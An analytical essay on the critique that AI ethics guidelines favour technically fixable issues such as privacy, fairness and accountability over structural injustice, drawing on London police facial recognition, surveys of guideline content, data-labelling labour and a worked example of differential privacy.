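# The critique that AI ethics favours technically fixable problems over structural injustice

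## What the critics object to

AI ethics is the study of how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence. The term also refers to the principles that companies, governments, universities and international organisations have published on the subject since the mid-2010s. Critics have long argued that the field favours problems engineers can fix. They say it gives most of its attention to matters such as privacy, accountability and fairness, which a better-built system can improve, and too little to the unequal social arrangements in which the system operates. The critics include philosophers, sociologists, economists, computer scientists and campaigners, and they do not agree on a remedy.

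### Face recognition in London

The use of live facial recognition by police in London illustrates the dispute. Cameras film people as they walk through a public place. Software turns each face into numbers, compares them with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, and alerts an officer when the similarity score passes a set threshold. The best-known complaint is that the software makes more mistakes with some racial groups than with others.

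In 2022 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the facial recognition software that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. Its researchers had recruited subjects walk through the crowd at five real deployments, then replayed the video against a large set of reference faces. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) found that the system recognised 89 per cent of the people it should have at the default threshold of 0.6. With a watchlist of 10,000, it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. Neither rate differed significantly by sex or ethnic group. At thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, however, significantly more Black subjects than white or Asian ones set off false alerts, so Mansfield's remedy was for the police to keep the software set at 0.6 or above.

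Both forces then reaffirmed their commitment to the technology, as Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on ‘improved’ facial recognition* reported. The Met went from 23 deployments in 2023 to 180 in 2024, according to the London Assembly's *Over half of all facial recognition deployments last year took place* (2025), a press release based on public data compiled by Green Party researchers. The researchers counted 92 of the 180 in areas where the Black share of the population exceeds the London average, including Thornton Heath in Croydon, where it is 40.1 per cent. The count is weaker evidence than the headline suggests, because the researchers had only approximate locations and 92 is barely more than half of 180, which means little without knowing how many London areas are above the average. But it seems clear that a good deal of the scanning happens in neighbourhoods with many Black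 residents.

If the laboratory's result holds on the street, the risk of a false alert each time a Black Londoner walks past a camera is no higher than for anyone else, and the engineers have made a worthwhile improvement. In February 2024 police stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, after the system matched him to a picture of his brother, and they threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints.

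But this risk applies each time someone walks past a camera, and some people pass cameras more often than others. If everyone faces the same chance *p* of a false alert at each pass, a person who passes *n* times can expect *n* × *p* false alerts. Someone who shops on a street where cameras are often deployed can therefore expect more false alerts than someone whose street never has them. Correct matches are unevenly spread too. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) warns that American police mugshot databases hold a disproportionate number of African Americans and Hispanics, who will therefore bear more of the effects of better recognition. The accuracy test also did not cover who picks the streets, who compiles the watchlist, or whether the residents had any say.

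It is less certain that the result holds on the street. In the year to September 2025, the Met scanned more than three million faces and recorded ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The sample is small, but if 40 per cent of the passers-by had been Black, roughly the share in Thornton Heath, eight or more of the ten false alerts would fall on Black people by chance only about once in eighty times. The make-up of the watchlists could explain part of the imbalance.

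The police have a serious answer to the wider complaint. They say that cameras go where crime is, and that the people who live there gain most from arrests. The Met made 962 arrests from the cameras in the same year, more than a quarter of them of people involved in violence against women and girls. In April 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge by Thompson and a privacy campaigner. The official summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) records that the force identifies crime hotspots from crime data, intelligence and operational experience. A critic will reply that crime data partly reflect where police have already looked. The judges had little occasion to consider that reply, because the claimants had not developed a separate discrimination case.

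After the ruling, the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, said in a statement printed in Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case* that "fairness, accuracy and accountability were part of the design from the beginning", and that the question was no longer whether to use the technology but why anyone would choose not to. The Met has continued to expand its use. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that it planned fixed cameras for the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, after a pilot in Croydon in which more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests. By November a hundred officers were trying out handheld scanners, according to the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2026). The West End is a shopping and entertainment district, so the expansion is not confined to Black neighbourhoods.

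A second British case is similar but does not involve street cameras. Police forces run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million photographs of people they have held in custody. Tests showed that in some circumstances the search algorithm wrongly returned members of certain demographic groups more often than others. The Home Office bought a replacement that can run with no significant demographic variation, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of the results. Replacing the algorithm changes how well police can search the collection but not whose photographs it contains.

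### The guidelines and their vocabulary

Rowley's fairness and accountability are standard terms in AI ethics guidelines, which are published lists of principles for building or using AI, usually without legal force. Google, Microsoft and IBM have issued them, and so have the OECD, an expert group of the European Commission and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84, of which 88 per cent had appeared after 2016. Companies had written 19, government agencies 18 and a federation of trade unions one. More than a third came from the United States and Britain, and none came from an African or South American country acting on its own. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives 117 documents for 2015 to 2020, with companies again the largest group of issuers.

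Many sets of AI ethics principles appeared in a short time, partly because AI systems had moved into courts, hospitals, banks and hiring offices, and some had failed in public. In May 2016, for example, the news organisation ProPublica reported that software American judges used to estimate defendants' risk of reoffending had wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Jobin and colleagues describe governments and international bodies responding to fears about such failures by appointing expert committees, which usually produced a set of principles.

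Critics also point to the self-interest of organisations that issue AI ethics documents. A review summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) sorts issuers' motives into social benefit, internal change, and outward strategy, such as displaying leadership or shaping policy. It finds that private organisations mostly promoted self-regulation to head off stricter rules, though the reviewers admit they had to guess when an issuer gave no motive. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2020) argues more bluntly that industry guidelines serve to persuade legislators that no specific laws are necessary. Critics call it ethics washing when organisations use ethical statements or procedures to improve their image or put off regulation without changing their conduct.

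Four terms recur in the guidelines and the argument about them. Privacy is people's control over information about themselves, including who collects it and what they do with it. Fairness usually means that a system does not treat people worse because of their race, sex or similar traits. Engineers check for it with a fairness metric, a formula that compares how a system treats or scores different groups. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must answer for what a system does and remedy any harm it causes. Explainability means that people can find out, in terms they understand, why a system produced a given result.

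The critics' central term, structural injustice, describes a condition in which ordinary rules, markets and habits together put some groups at systematic risk of domination or deprivation, often without any single wrongdoer. A Black teenager in Croydon, for example, might face a scan on every trip to the shops even though no programmer, officer or judge wanted this. The absence of a culprit is central to the theory of the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, on whom many of the critics draw.

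### Four separate claims

The critique is easiest to assess as a chain of four claims:

1. AI ethics guidelines concentrate on a few themes, chiefly privacy, fairness and accountability.
2. These are technically tractable issues, meaning ethical concerns that someone can state as a measurable property of a system and improve by engineering.
3. A system can satisfy every such requirement and leave unjust arrangements in place.
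4. The focus on these themes helps those who already hold power, where power is the ability to decide what a system is for, who is subject to it and who gains from it.

None of these claims entails the next, and each needs its own kind of evidence, though critics often present them as one. Counting themes in documents can show that guidelines emphasise privacy, but not why. Engineers may find privacy manageable, or the public may worry about it and data protection law may already require it. A theme's popularity also doesn't show whether engineering can address it. Accountability appears in most guidelines, but much of it seems to be a matter for courts and managers.

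The claim that injustice remains after a technical fix does not depend on the content of guidelines. Even if every guideline covered policing at length, equal error rates in Croydon would not change which streets have cameras. The London case supports the claim fairly well, at least for anyone who thinks the pattern of policing was already unjust, but someone who thinks the cameras are in the right places will see no remaining injustice.

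The claim about power is the hardest to establish, because it concerns effects. A fairness requirement might leave an injustice untouched and still cost the powerful money or expose them to lawsuits. It might also help them for reasons unrelated to engineering. The 2020 review of motives observes that some of the mechanisms in the guidelines would be too onerous for small firms, which would entrench the large ones. In Rowley's statement, the Met, a powerful institution, cited fairness in support of a technology it wanted to expand, but this does not show that it would have bought fewer cameras without the accuracy tests.

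### From a blind spot to a critique of the field

The argument slightly predates most of the guidelines. In October 2016 Crawford and Calo published a short article in *Nature*, *There is a blind spot in AI research*. They mainly criticised the fashion for worrying about superintelligent machines when untested systems were already in use in hospitals and courtrooms. They reviewed three existing responses: complying with industry practice and law, designing systems around users' values, and thought experiments such as the self-driving car that must choose whom to hit. They thought all three were valuable but insufficient, even together. They pointed out that designing around values tends to assume the system will be built, and gives little help in deciding whether it should be.

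Crawford and Calo proposed a "social-systems analysis", which would follow a system's effects on all parties from conception to regulation. One example was a Chicago police tool for identifying people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study had found that the tool made those people more likely to be targeted by police and did not reduce crime. Crawford and Calo asked whether the police were using similar techniques to find officers likely to commit misconduct. That question is about power in the sense given above, and someone measuring only the tool's accuracy would have no reason to ask it.

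A year later the *AI Now 2017 Report* (2017), from the AI Now Institute, a research group Crawford had co-founded, extended the criticism to technical work on bias itself. It described bias as long-term and structural, and warned that looking for a one-time "fix" risked oversimplifying social systems. As AI ethics guidelines multiplied, Hagendorff directed the critique at them, observing in a comparison of 22 documents that the most frequent themes were those for which technical fixes existed or were possible. The sample included four reports from AI Now, itself one of the critics. Hagendorff's 2021 sequel went further, arguing that even a fair, explainable, private and robust system could serve oppression or damage the environment, and that ethicists should ask whether AI belongs in a given domain at all.

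Large companies have since set up responsible-AI teams and ethics boards, and some of the criticism has changed accordingly. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study of major AI organisations, takes these teams and boards as given and attributes the weakening of ethical oversight to competitive pressure.

### Varieties of the critique

Some critiques are philosophical and concern whether the guidelines have the right idea of justice or of knowledge. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026) is a radical example. A typical face-recognition system reduces a scene of about two million pixel values to an aligned face of 12,544 pixels, then to 512 numbers, then to one similarity score and a yes or no. Da Hora, a computer scientist, argues that the harm lies in letting an institution treat that output as the person's identity, so better accuracy cannot remove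 it. This goes well beyond the four claims, because on this view even a system that was accurate, evenly deployed and democratically approved would be harmful. A reader can accept everything said above about Croydon without accepting this argument.

Sociologists tend to object to the word "bias". Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, argues that debates about biased AI cover topics that scholars of inequality have long studied with more specific terms and theories, and that concern about systems reproducing society's biases should start from how societies continually reproduce inequality anyway. A less developed economic critique is aimed more at the direction of AI development than at ethics guidelines. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, argue that pursuing autonomous machines that outperform humans tends to concentrate power, resources and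 decisions in an engineering elite.

The most direct objection comes from activists. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, the software developer and organiser Hassein (2017) supports the fight against biased software in principle but asks who would benefit from a machine that reliably identifies Black people. Because the police would run it, Hassein sees some temporary advantage in being hard to recognise and would rather ban them from using the technology, a demand that later campaigns took up. On this view, the technical fix itself does harm because it makes the system better at watching Black people.

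Hassein's position goes much further than Crawford and Calo's. They would keep the accuracy test and add questions about whether and where to deploy a system, while Hassein argues that passing the test makes the cameras worse. Shaun Thompson's case somewhat weakens Hassein's view, since an inaccurate tool can still lead police to stop an innocent man.

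## What AI ethics guidelines and research discuss, and what they leave out

Much of the evidence for the first claim, that guidelines concentrate on a few themes, comes from researchers who collected the documents and counted what was in them. Hagendorff's comparison of 22 guidelines is one of the smaller counts, but it matters most to the critique because Hagendorff also attributed the concentration to the availability of technical fixes. That explanation holds up less well than the count itself, which is fairly sound.

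### How Hagendorff counted

Hagendorff entered six phrases, such as "AI ethics" and "AI principles", into six search services and followed every link in the first 25 results. Hagendorff found a few more documents through the references in those results and a public inventory kept by AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group. The review then excluded anything more than five years old, anything not in English, most documents about a single country, most corporate policies, and guidelines on robots or big data rather than AI. Hagendorff kept documents from the European Union, the Obama administration and the Beijing Academy because they represented the three AI "superpowers", and kept the short lists of principles from Google, Microsoft, DeepMind, OpenAI and IBM because the press had made them well known.

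The resulting documents vary widely in length. Microsoft's principles run to 75 words, and a design manual from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, runs to 108,092. Hagendorff listed 22 topics and marked each one that a guideline explicitly discussed in at least a paragraph. Brief mentions counted only if the whole document consisted of them. Hagendorff does not mention a second reader checking the marks. The totals were as follows.

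| Guidelines (of 22) | Topics |
|---|---|
| 18 | Privacy; fairness, non-discrimination and justice |
| 17 | Accountability |
| 16 | Transparency; safety and cybersecurity; common good, sustainability and well-being |
| 12 | Human oversight and auditing |
| 11 | Solidarity, inclusion and social cohesion |
| 10 | Explainability; links between science and policy; legislation and the legal status of AI |
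| 9 | Future of employment and worker rights |
| 8 | Research funding; public awareness; military and other dual uses; particular fields such as health |
| 7 | Human autonomy; diversity among AI developers |
| 4 | Certification of AI products |
| 3 | Protection of whistleblowers |
| 2 | Cultural differences; hidden costs, such as data labelling, content moderation, energy and resources |

Privacy, fairness and accountability each appear in about four-fifths of the guidelines, and Hagendorff calls them the apparent minimum for an ethically sound system. Only two documents, the Montréal Declaration and AI Now's 2019 report, explicitly address democratic control of AI. Hardly any discuss political abuse, such as automated propaganda, and none bring up companies paying for university AI research. Several praise AI as an aid to sustainability without mentioning the lithium mining it depends on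 or the electronic waste it produces.

Industry guidelines covered 9.1 topics on average and scientific ones 10.8, but this small gap depends on how the IEEE is classified. Hagendorff counted both versions of the IEEE's manual, which cover 14 and 18 topics, as industry guidelines. Without them, the industry average falls to 6.8. The scientific average also relies heavily on one organisation, as four of its nine documents are AI Now reports. Without those, it falls to 10.0. Excluding both sets of documents makes the gap wider than the published one, but the comparison is then between six mostly very short industry documents and five mostly long scientific ones.

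Hagendorff also linked the choice of topics to the authors' sex. The psychologist Carol Gilligan argued in the 1980s that men tend to approach moral problems through rules and calculation, and women through care for particular people. Hagendorff regards a list headed by privacy, fairness and accountability as the male approach, and notes that women made up 41.7 per cent of the named authors but only 31.3 per cent without the AI Now reports. The evidence is thin, because only half of the guidelines gave usable figures for authorship and nobody compared documents by men and women on the same subject.

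### Whether technical fixes explain the ranking

Hagendorff coded the topics but did not rate how easily each could be fixed by technical means. The statement that the most frequent topics have technical fixes describes only the top of the table and is supported by examples: software toolkits for measuring bias, research on explainable AI, and methods for analysing data without exposing individuals. A proper test would rate all 22 topics on how fixable they are, ideally using raters who don't know the counts, and then check whether the ratings predicted the ranking.

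The published totals allow a rough version of that test, assuming that engineers can do something substantial about privacy, fairness, accountability, transparency, safety and explainability. Those six topics appear in 15.8 guidelines on average, and the other sixteen in 7.8. The association therefore exists in this sample, and it hardly changes if accountability and transparency, which depend heavily on managers and courts, are moved into the second group (15.5 against 8.8).

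But the comparison makes the explanation look stronger than it is, because the topics are not equally broad. Privacy and fairness are general values that almost any document on ethics would mention. The second group contains many narrow proposals, such as certifying products and protecting whistleblowers. The general values in that group appear fairly often. The common good, sustainability and well-being appear in 16 guidelines, as many as transparency, and solidarity appears in 11, one more than explainability, which is about as technical as any topic on the list.

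Energy use is further evidence that tractability cannot fully explain which problems guidelines discuss. Anyone with access to a data centre's meters can measure it, and engineers can reduce it with more efficient chips and models. Yet only two guidelines discuss AI's hidden costs, which include energy use. This may be because few people in 2019 thought AI used enough electricity to matter, or because companies preferred not to draw attention to it.

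A mark for fairness also shows little about what a guideline recommends. Hagendorff's category combines fairness, non-discrimination and justice, so a document that recommends a bias-testing toolkit and one that recommends redistributing wealth would each get one mark. A critic who wants to show that guidelines treat justice as an engineering problem has to read their paragraphs on justice rather than rely on the totals.

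What counts as an omission depends on what the analyst thinks guidelines should contain. Hagendorff separated omissions with no good reason, such as hidden social and ecological costs, from justifiable ones. The justifiable ones included artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could do most of the intellectual work people do, which Hagendorff considered "purely speculative". Hagendorff conceded that guidelines might still discuss it as a possible subject for prohibitions, since many AI researchers thought it likely. Leading developers and legislators now treat such systems as a practical problem, so someone compiling the list today would probably count the topic as a serious omission. That would complicate the critique that guidelines favour technically fixable problems, because they left this topic out even though much of the research on controlling advanced AI is technical.

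### What larger surveys found

Jobin and colleagues grouped the contents of their 84 documents under eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. As in Hagendorff's smaller sample, a few principles appeared in most of the documents, but privacy, which was joint first in that sample, came fifth in this one and appeared in little more than half of the documents.

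The larger survey weakens one of the objections to Hagendorff's explanation. Solidarity appeared in only 6 of the 84 documents and sustainability in 14. These counts are low partly because the two surveys grouped topics differently. Hagendorff counted solidarity together with inclusion, which Jobin and colleagues put under justice and fairness, and sustainability together with the common good and well-being, which they put under beneficence, or doing good. Beneficence appeared in 41 documents. Guidelines therefore commonly express vague goodwill towards society but rarely treat solidarity or the environment as distinct subjects.

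Jobin and colleagues also found that issuers of guidelines differed on how to achieve transparency. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while the private sector proposed most of the technical solutions. This is better evidence for the critics than a count of themes, because it compares what different issuers recommended for the same goal.

Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, summarise a 2020 survey by Fjeld and colleagues, which found fairness in all 36 documents it covered, privacy and accountability in 97 per cent each, and transparency or explainability in 94 per cent. Corrêa and colleagues then collected 200 documents of their own, in five languages and from 37 countries. They included robotics and data science, which Hagendorff had left out, and identified 17 principles. They created a heading only for an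 idea that appeared more than ten times. Labour rights and the rights of children each got one, while privacy had 137 descriptions.

Corrêa and colleagues also found that about half of the documents (52 per cent) addressed both present-day problems, such as algorithmic discrimination, and longer-term ones, a category that included lost jobs, environmental damage and interference in democracy. This is a wider range of concerns than critics sometimes suggest. Only 2 per cent of the documents offered any practical tool for carrying out their principles, such as a questionnaire or a piece of software. Similarly, Hagendorff had found that almost all of the 22 guidelines suggested that technical solutions existed, but only two contained any technical explanation, and very little of it.

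Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, come closest to testing whether tractability shapes the choice of topics. They collected 112 documents published between January 2016 and July 2019: 54 from governments and international bodies, 26 from the private sector and 32 from non-governmental organisations, including universities. They scored each document's coverage of 25 topics as 0 (absent), 1 (minor) or 2 (substantive). Two people coded every document separately, then spent more than forty hours reconciling their scores. Unlike Hagendorff, they treated bias and inequality as separate topics, because many documents discussed them separately.

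The five leading topics overall were social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability. Hagendorff's explanation fits all of them except social responsibility, which Schiff and colleagues compare to beneficence and the public good.

The documents differed more clearly by sector. Private documents covered 12 of the 25 topics on average, against 16.6 for public ones and 15.5 for non-governmental ones. According to Schiff and colleagues, the private sector tended to emphasise issues with apparent technical fixes, such as algorithmic bias and transparency. Governments gave more attention to unemployment and economic growth, and non-governmental organisations to accountability, misinformation and hostile uses of AI. Roughly three-quarters of the private documents were written by a single organisation or a small closed group, while about half of the public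 ones had involved wide consultation.

Length may explain some of this, since private documents averaged 14 pages, public ones 39 and non-governmental ones 46. When Schiff and colleagues looked only at the topics each document covered, the depth of discussion was similar in all three sectors. The private sector also gave relatively high priority to social responsibility and trust, which are not mainly engineering matters, perhaps because companies want customers to think well of them. Neither Hagendorff nor Schiff's team rated topics for tractability. Schiff's team noticed which topics companies emphasised and judged afterwards that many had technical fixes.

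The surveys support the claim that guidelines concentrate on a few themes. The same few are the most common in every survey, even though the researchers used different samples and headings. The link with technical fixes is plausible for company documents but weaker for guidelines as a whole. The evidence mainly describes the late 2010s. Hagendorff's documents date from 2019 or earlier, the sample used by Schiff's team ends in July 2019, and nearly two-thirds of Corrêa's sample came out between 2017 and 2019. Most of these guidelines predate the chatbots that brought AI to a mass public, and newer ones may have different priorities.

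### What researchers write about

Companies have reasons to be careful about what they put in public statements of principles. Academic researchers have more freedom, so they might do better. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) examined 526 papers from the two leading AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, covering 2018 to 2021. They read each paper's abstract, introduction and closing sections and coded it on three scales.

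The first scale rated concreteness. A paper was concrete if it dealt with an existing application or particular people, and abstract if it relied only on universal principles, thought experiments or mathematical formulations. The second scale rated how far a paper addressed unequal impact. A paper was strong if its main purpose was to expose or tackle the unequal effects of a system, medium if it dealt with them substantially, weak if it only mentioned them, and agnostic if it did not discuss effects on people or groups. The coders used a fifth label, inadequate, for papers they considered naive or harmful on the subject. The third scale recorded whether a paper that discussed unequal impact named the groups affected.

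Two people independently coded 91 per cent of the papers. Birhane and colleagues measured the coders' agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The values were 0.93 for concreteness, 0.91 for unequal impact and 0.92 for naming groups, which are very high for judgements of this kind.

From 2018 to 2021, 40 per cent of the papers did not mention unequal impact and another 31 per cent only mentioned it. But the share that did not mention it fell from 61 per cent in 2018 to 29 per cent in 2021, while the combined share of medium and strong papers rose from 12 to 37 per cent. The share of concrete papers rose from 41 to 59 per cent.

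Nearly all of the silent papers in 2018 came from AIES, where 70 per cent of papers were silent that year and 34 per cent in 2021. FAccT had only two silent papers in 2018, 12 per cent of a very small programme, and 18 in 2021, or 22 per cent. FAccT also grew faster than AIES, which lowered the overall percentage slightly. If the two conferences had kept their 2018 shares of the papers, about 32 per cent would have been silent in 2021 instead of 29. The improvement therefore came mostly from a change in what AIES published.

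It is less clear what the improvement means, because the scale measures attention to unequal effects, which falls short of attention to structural injustice. A paper that proposes a new fairness metric and discusses race and sex at length as protected attributes could be rated medium, even though this is the kind of work the critics object to. Birhane and colleagues seem aware of this, because they added a close reading of papers that used data on a US court risk score. Many of these papers tried to make the score fairer without examining how the data was produced or whether a better score would help the people it was applied to.

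High agreement between coders also doesn't show that their categories were reasonable. Birhane and colleagues rated as inadequate a paper describing a model, built with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office, to predict who was likely to be arrested again so that the city could offer them social services. They acknowledge that its discussion of equity was healthy, but fault it for barely considering how such predictions would affect people already involved with the police and courts. Other readers might think it sensible to use predictions to help people before they are arrested again. Birhane and colleagues also found a paper on the Chinese social credit system compelling, but it did not fit their categories at all. A paper that doesn't discuss structural injustice may address some other serious problem.

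A more recent comparison, *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026), covers only fairness. It analysed 45 reviews of fairness research in software engineering and 25 studies from human sciences such as sociology, law and communication. All 45 engineering reviews defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in how a system's results are distributed, and 19 also treated it as a formal property of the system. Of the 25 human-science studies, 23 defined it as a social and political matter shaped by history and power. The remedies differed accordingly. Of the engineering reviews, 39 discussed adjusting the model or algorithm and 5 discussed legal regulation.

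The contrast is partly a product of the method. One of the two criteria for including a human-science study was that it criticised engineers' approaches to fair technology, so unsurprisingly 20 of the 25 accused practitioners of failing to deal with social complexity. Valença and de Souza Santos were also comparing reviews, which summarise a field, with individual studies, which can take a position. The engineering results are more telling, because the difficulty mentioned most often was that fairness depends on context. Some reviews said outright that technical methods do not reach the root causes of discrimination. Engineers often seem to know about the problem and continue to work on the part they can measure.

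Valença and de Souza Santos illustrate what a metric can miss with a case from Rio de Janeiro, where several Uber drivers were killed after navigation software sent them through areas controlled by militias. A fairness metric could compare how often drivers from different groups were sent there, but equal exposure to danger is not obviously the right goal. The example slightly understates what engineers could do, since they could mark dangerous areas on maps and route drivers around them. That technical fix would address safety rather than fairness, and the militias would still control those areas.

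### The people who label the data

The hidden costs at the bottom of Hagendorff's table include the labour of preparing data. Many AI systems learn from examples that people have labelled. A worker might draw a box around each pedestrian in a street scene, transcribe a recording, or mark a piece of text as abusive. Chatbot developers also pay people to compare answers and pick the better one, then train the system to produce more answers like those preferred. Much of this work goes through contractors or online platforms, so the people who do it are seldom on the developer's payroll.

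Guidelines do discuss work, but they focus mainly on the risk that AI will replace or disrupt existing jobs and give much less attention to the jobs AI creates in its own supply chain. Nine of the 22 guidelines Hagendorff reviewed covered employment and worker rights. *Politics by Automatic Means?* (Cole, Cant and colleagues, 2022) examines how four prominent sets of principles treat work. The OECD affirms international labour rights and wants governments to prepare for changes in the labour market. UNESCO asks governments to monitor the effects of AI on labour rights and to retrain workers at risk. The European Parliament's principles mention concern about jobs and list workers as one of nine groups with a stake in AI. A US presidential order on AI in government does not specifically discuss work.

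Cole and colleagues argue that the academic literature has the same gap. They searched Scopus, a database of research papers, for "AI ethics" and got 2,922 results. Adding the word "work" reduced these to 1,321, of which 309 were in the social sciences, and 58 of those discussed work and employment. However, the 58 are nearly a fifth of the 309 papers the team examined in detail, and the search missed papers that use "labour" or "employment" but not "work", so the figure is weaker evidence of a gap than it may seem. Still, most of the 58 were about topics such as recruitment software and well-being, so the broader point about pay and conditions probably stands.

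The evidence on pay is patchy because no register of data workers exists and platforms rarely publish earnings. Hara and colleagues (2018), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, recorded 3.8 million tasks done by 2,676 people on Amazon's platform for small online jobs. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4 per cent earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. The result depends on how unpaid time is counted, such as time spent searching for tasks or doing work that the client then rejects. The average client paid more than $11 an hour, but lower-paying clients posted far more of the work.

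Working conditions for data labellers can be worse than the pay. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, had paid workers in Kenya between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax to label passages describing sexual abuse, torture and suicide. OpenAI needed the labels to train a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT. All four workers Time interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. Sama replied that workers could take home up to $3.74 an hour, and the legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52, so the wages were not unusual locally. Whether they were fair depends on whether one compares them with other Kenyan wages or with the $12.50 an hour OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama, which also had to cover Sama's other costs.

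These figures are several years old. AI companies now also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade difficult examples, often at professional rates, so a single average for "data workers" would mean little. The low-paid work continues, and the people who do it have much less bargaining power than these professionals.

The Kenyan case shows how a topic near the top of the table can depend on one at the bottom. The filter was a safety measure and would count as progress under a guideline on safe systems. Someone testing the finished chatbot would see less abusive text but could not tell what the labellers had earned or how they were coping.

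Ease of measurement does not fully explain the bias in the guidelines, though critics often say that AI ethics prefers what it can measure. An hourly wage is much easier to measure than fairness, and a company can raise it by changing a contract. Pay is missing from the list of technically tractable issues because no amount of work on the model will change it. Its absence fits Hagendorff's explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that companies would rather not publish principles that raise their own costs. The surveys cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

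### Whether other fields already cover it

One reasonable defence of these omissions is that ethics has a division of labour. Business ethicists already study low-paid platform work, environmental ethicists study mining and pollution, and large companies often have a separate code of conduct for suppliers. An AI guideline that tried to include all this would be longer and vaguer, and its writers would know little about wages or ecosystems. On this view, privacy and fairness come first because AI ethics is best placed to handle them.

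Hagendorff later anticipated this objection and replied that the borders between these fields are not that clear. AI ethicists already discuss discrimination, accountability and autonomous weapons rather than leaving them to social ethics, law and military ethics respectively. If AI's involvement justifies covering those subjects, it also justifies covering data labelling, which exists largely to serve AI. Hagendorff proposes that AI ethics should take the lead on any issue directly connected with the development or use of AI systems, since other branches of ethics would be less well equipped to address it.

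The reply is convincing about consistency but less so about who should lead. A specialist in labour law probably knows more about underpaid contractors than a specialist in algorithmic fairness. The test would also cover a very wide range of issues. Hagendorff applies it to animal experiments that inspire the design of neural networks, and the same reasoning might extend it to the cement in data centres.

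A better test of the defence may be whether the other field's rules reach the people concerned, and often they do not. Many platform workers are legally self-employed, so minimum-wage laws do not protect them, and the developer's home regulator may have no authority over a contractor in another country. An AI guideline loses little by omitting pay if a supplier code sets a decent rate and someone enforces it. Where no such rule applies, neither field covers pay, and a developer can meet every principle in its AI guideline while the people who label its data earn $2 an hour.

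## How privacy, explainability and accountability become technical requirements

Engineers cannot build a principle such as privacy into software until someone decides what would count as respecting it. Usually they choose a property of the system to represent the moral concern, then a test for that property. The critics' second claim is that the favourite themes of AI ethics suit this approach. The claim holds well for privacy and fairly well for explainability, but it holds for accountability only if one accepts a much weaker idea of the term.

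### Privacy and the tenant survey

People worry about privacy for several reasons. They may not want a neighbour to know about their debts, or a company to collect the information at all, or a landlord to use it against them. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, deals with a narrower worry, that the published results of an analysis will give away something about one person because that person's data went into it. The chosen property is that the results should be nearly as likely whatever any one person's record contains. An analysis M has this property at level ε (epsilon) if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set of results S,

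Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) in S]

Here Pr means probability, and exp(ε) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power ε. If ε is zero, the two probabilities must be equal, so the results reveal nothing about anyone and are useless. A larger ε allows more accurate results but gives weaker protection. The test is to calculate how far apart the two probabilities can get.

Suppose a company that advises landlords asks all 10,000 tenants in a district whether they paid rent late in the past year. Each tenant privately uses a randomising device and gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one otherwise. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed this method in 1965. A tenant who paid late says yes with probability 3/4, and one who paid on time says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

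If 20 per cent of the tenants paid late, the expected share of yes answers is (0.20 × 0.75) + (0.80 × 0.25) = 0.35. The company knows the odds, so it can estimate the true rate by subtracting 0.25 from the share of yes answers and dividing by 0.5, which here gives (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.20. With 10,000 answers, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is a little under one percentage point.

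A single answer reveals little. Someone who knows the district's rate and sees one tenant's yes should raise the probability that this tenant paid late from 20 to 43 per cent, so the tenant probably still paid on time. The protection weakens with repetition because the epsilons add up. If the company asked the same question twelve times, with fresh randomness each time, ε would reach about 13 and the answers would expose most of the late payers.

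Suppose a landlord buys the district figure, sees that the rate next door is only 10 per cent, and raises deposits for everyone in the first district. The four-fifths of tenants who paid on time must pay more too. This does not breach the privacy guarantee, and no tenant could have prevented it by answering differently, since one changed answer moves the estimate by 0.02 of a percentage point.

Defenders of differential privacy reply that it was never meant to prevent inferences about groups. In their textbook *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014), Dwork and Roth discuss a study that finds smoking causes cancer. An insurer may then raise a smoker's premium, but it would have done so whether or not that smoker took part, so on their view the study did not breach the smoker's privacy. This seems right as a defence of the definition, since a rule against all inferences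 about groups would end most medical research and rule out the figures a tenants' association might use to argue for a later rent day. But the tenants still have a complaint. Whether landlords may set deposits by district is a matter for housing law, and the company cannot settle it by showing that its survey was private.

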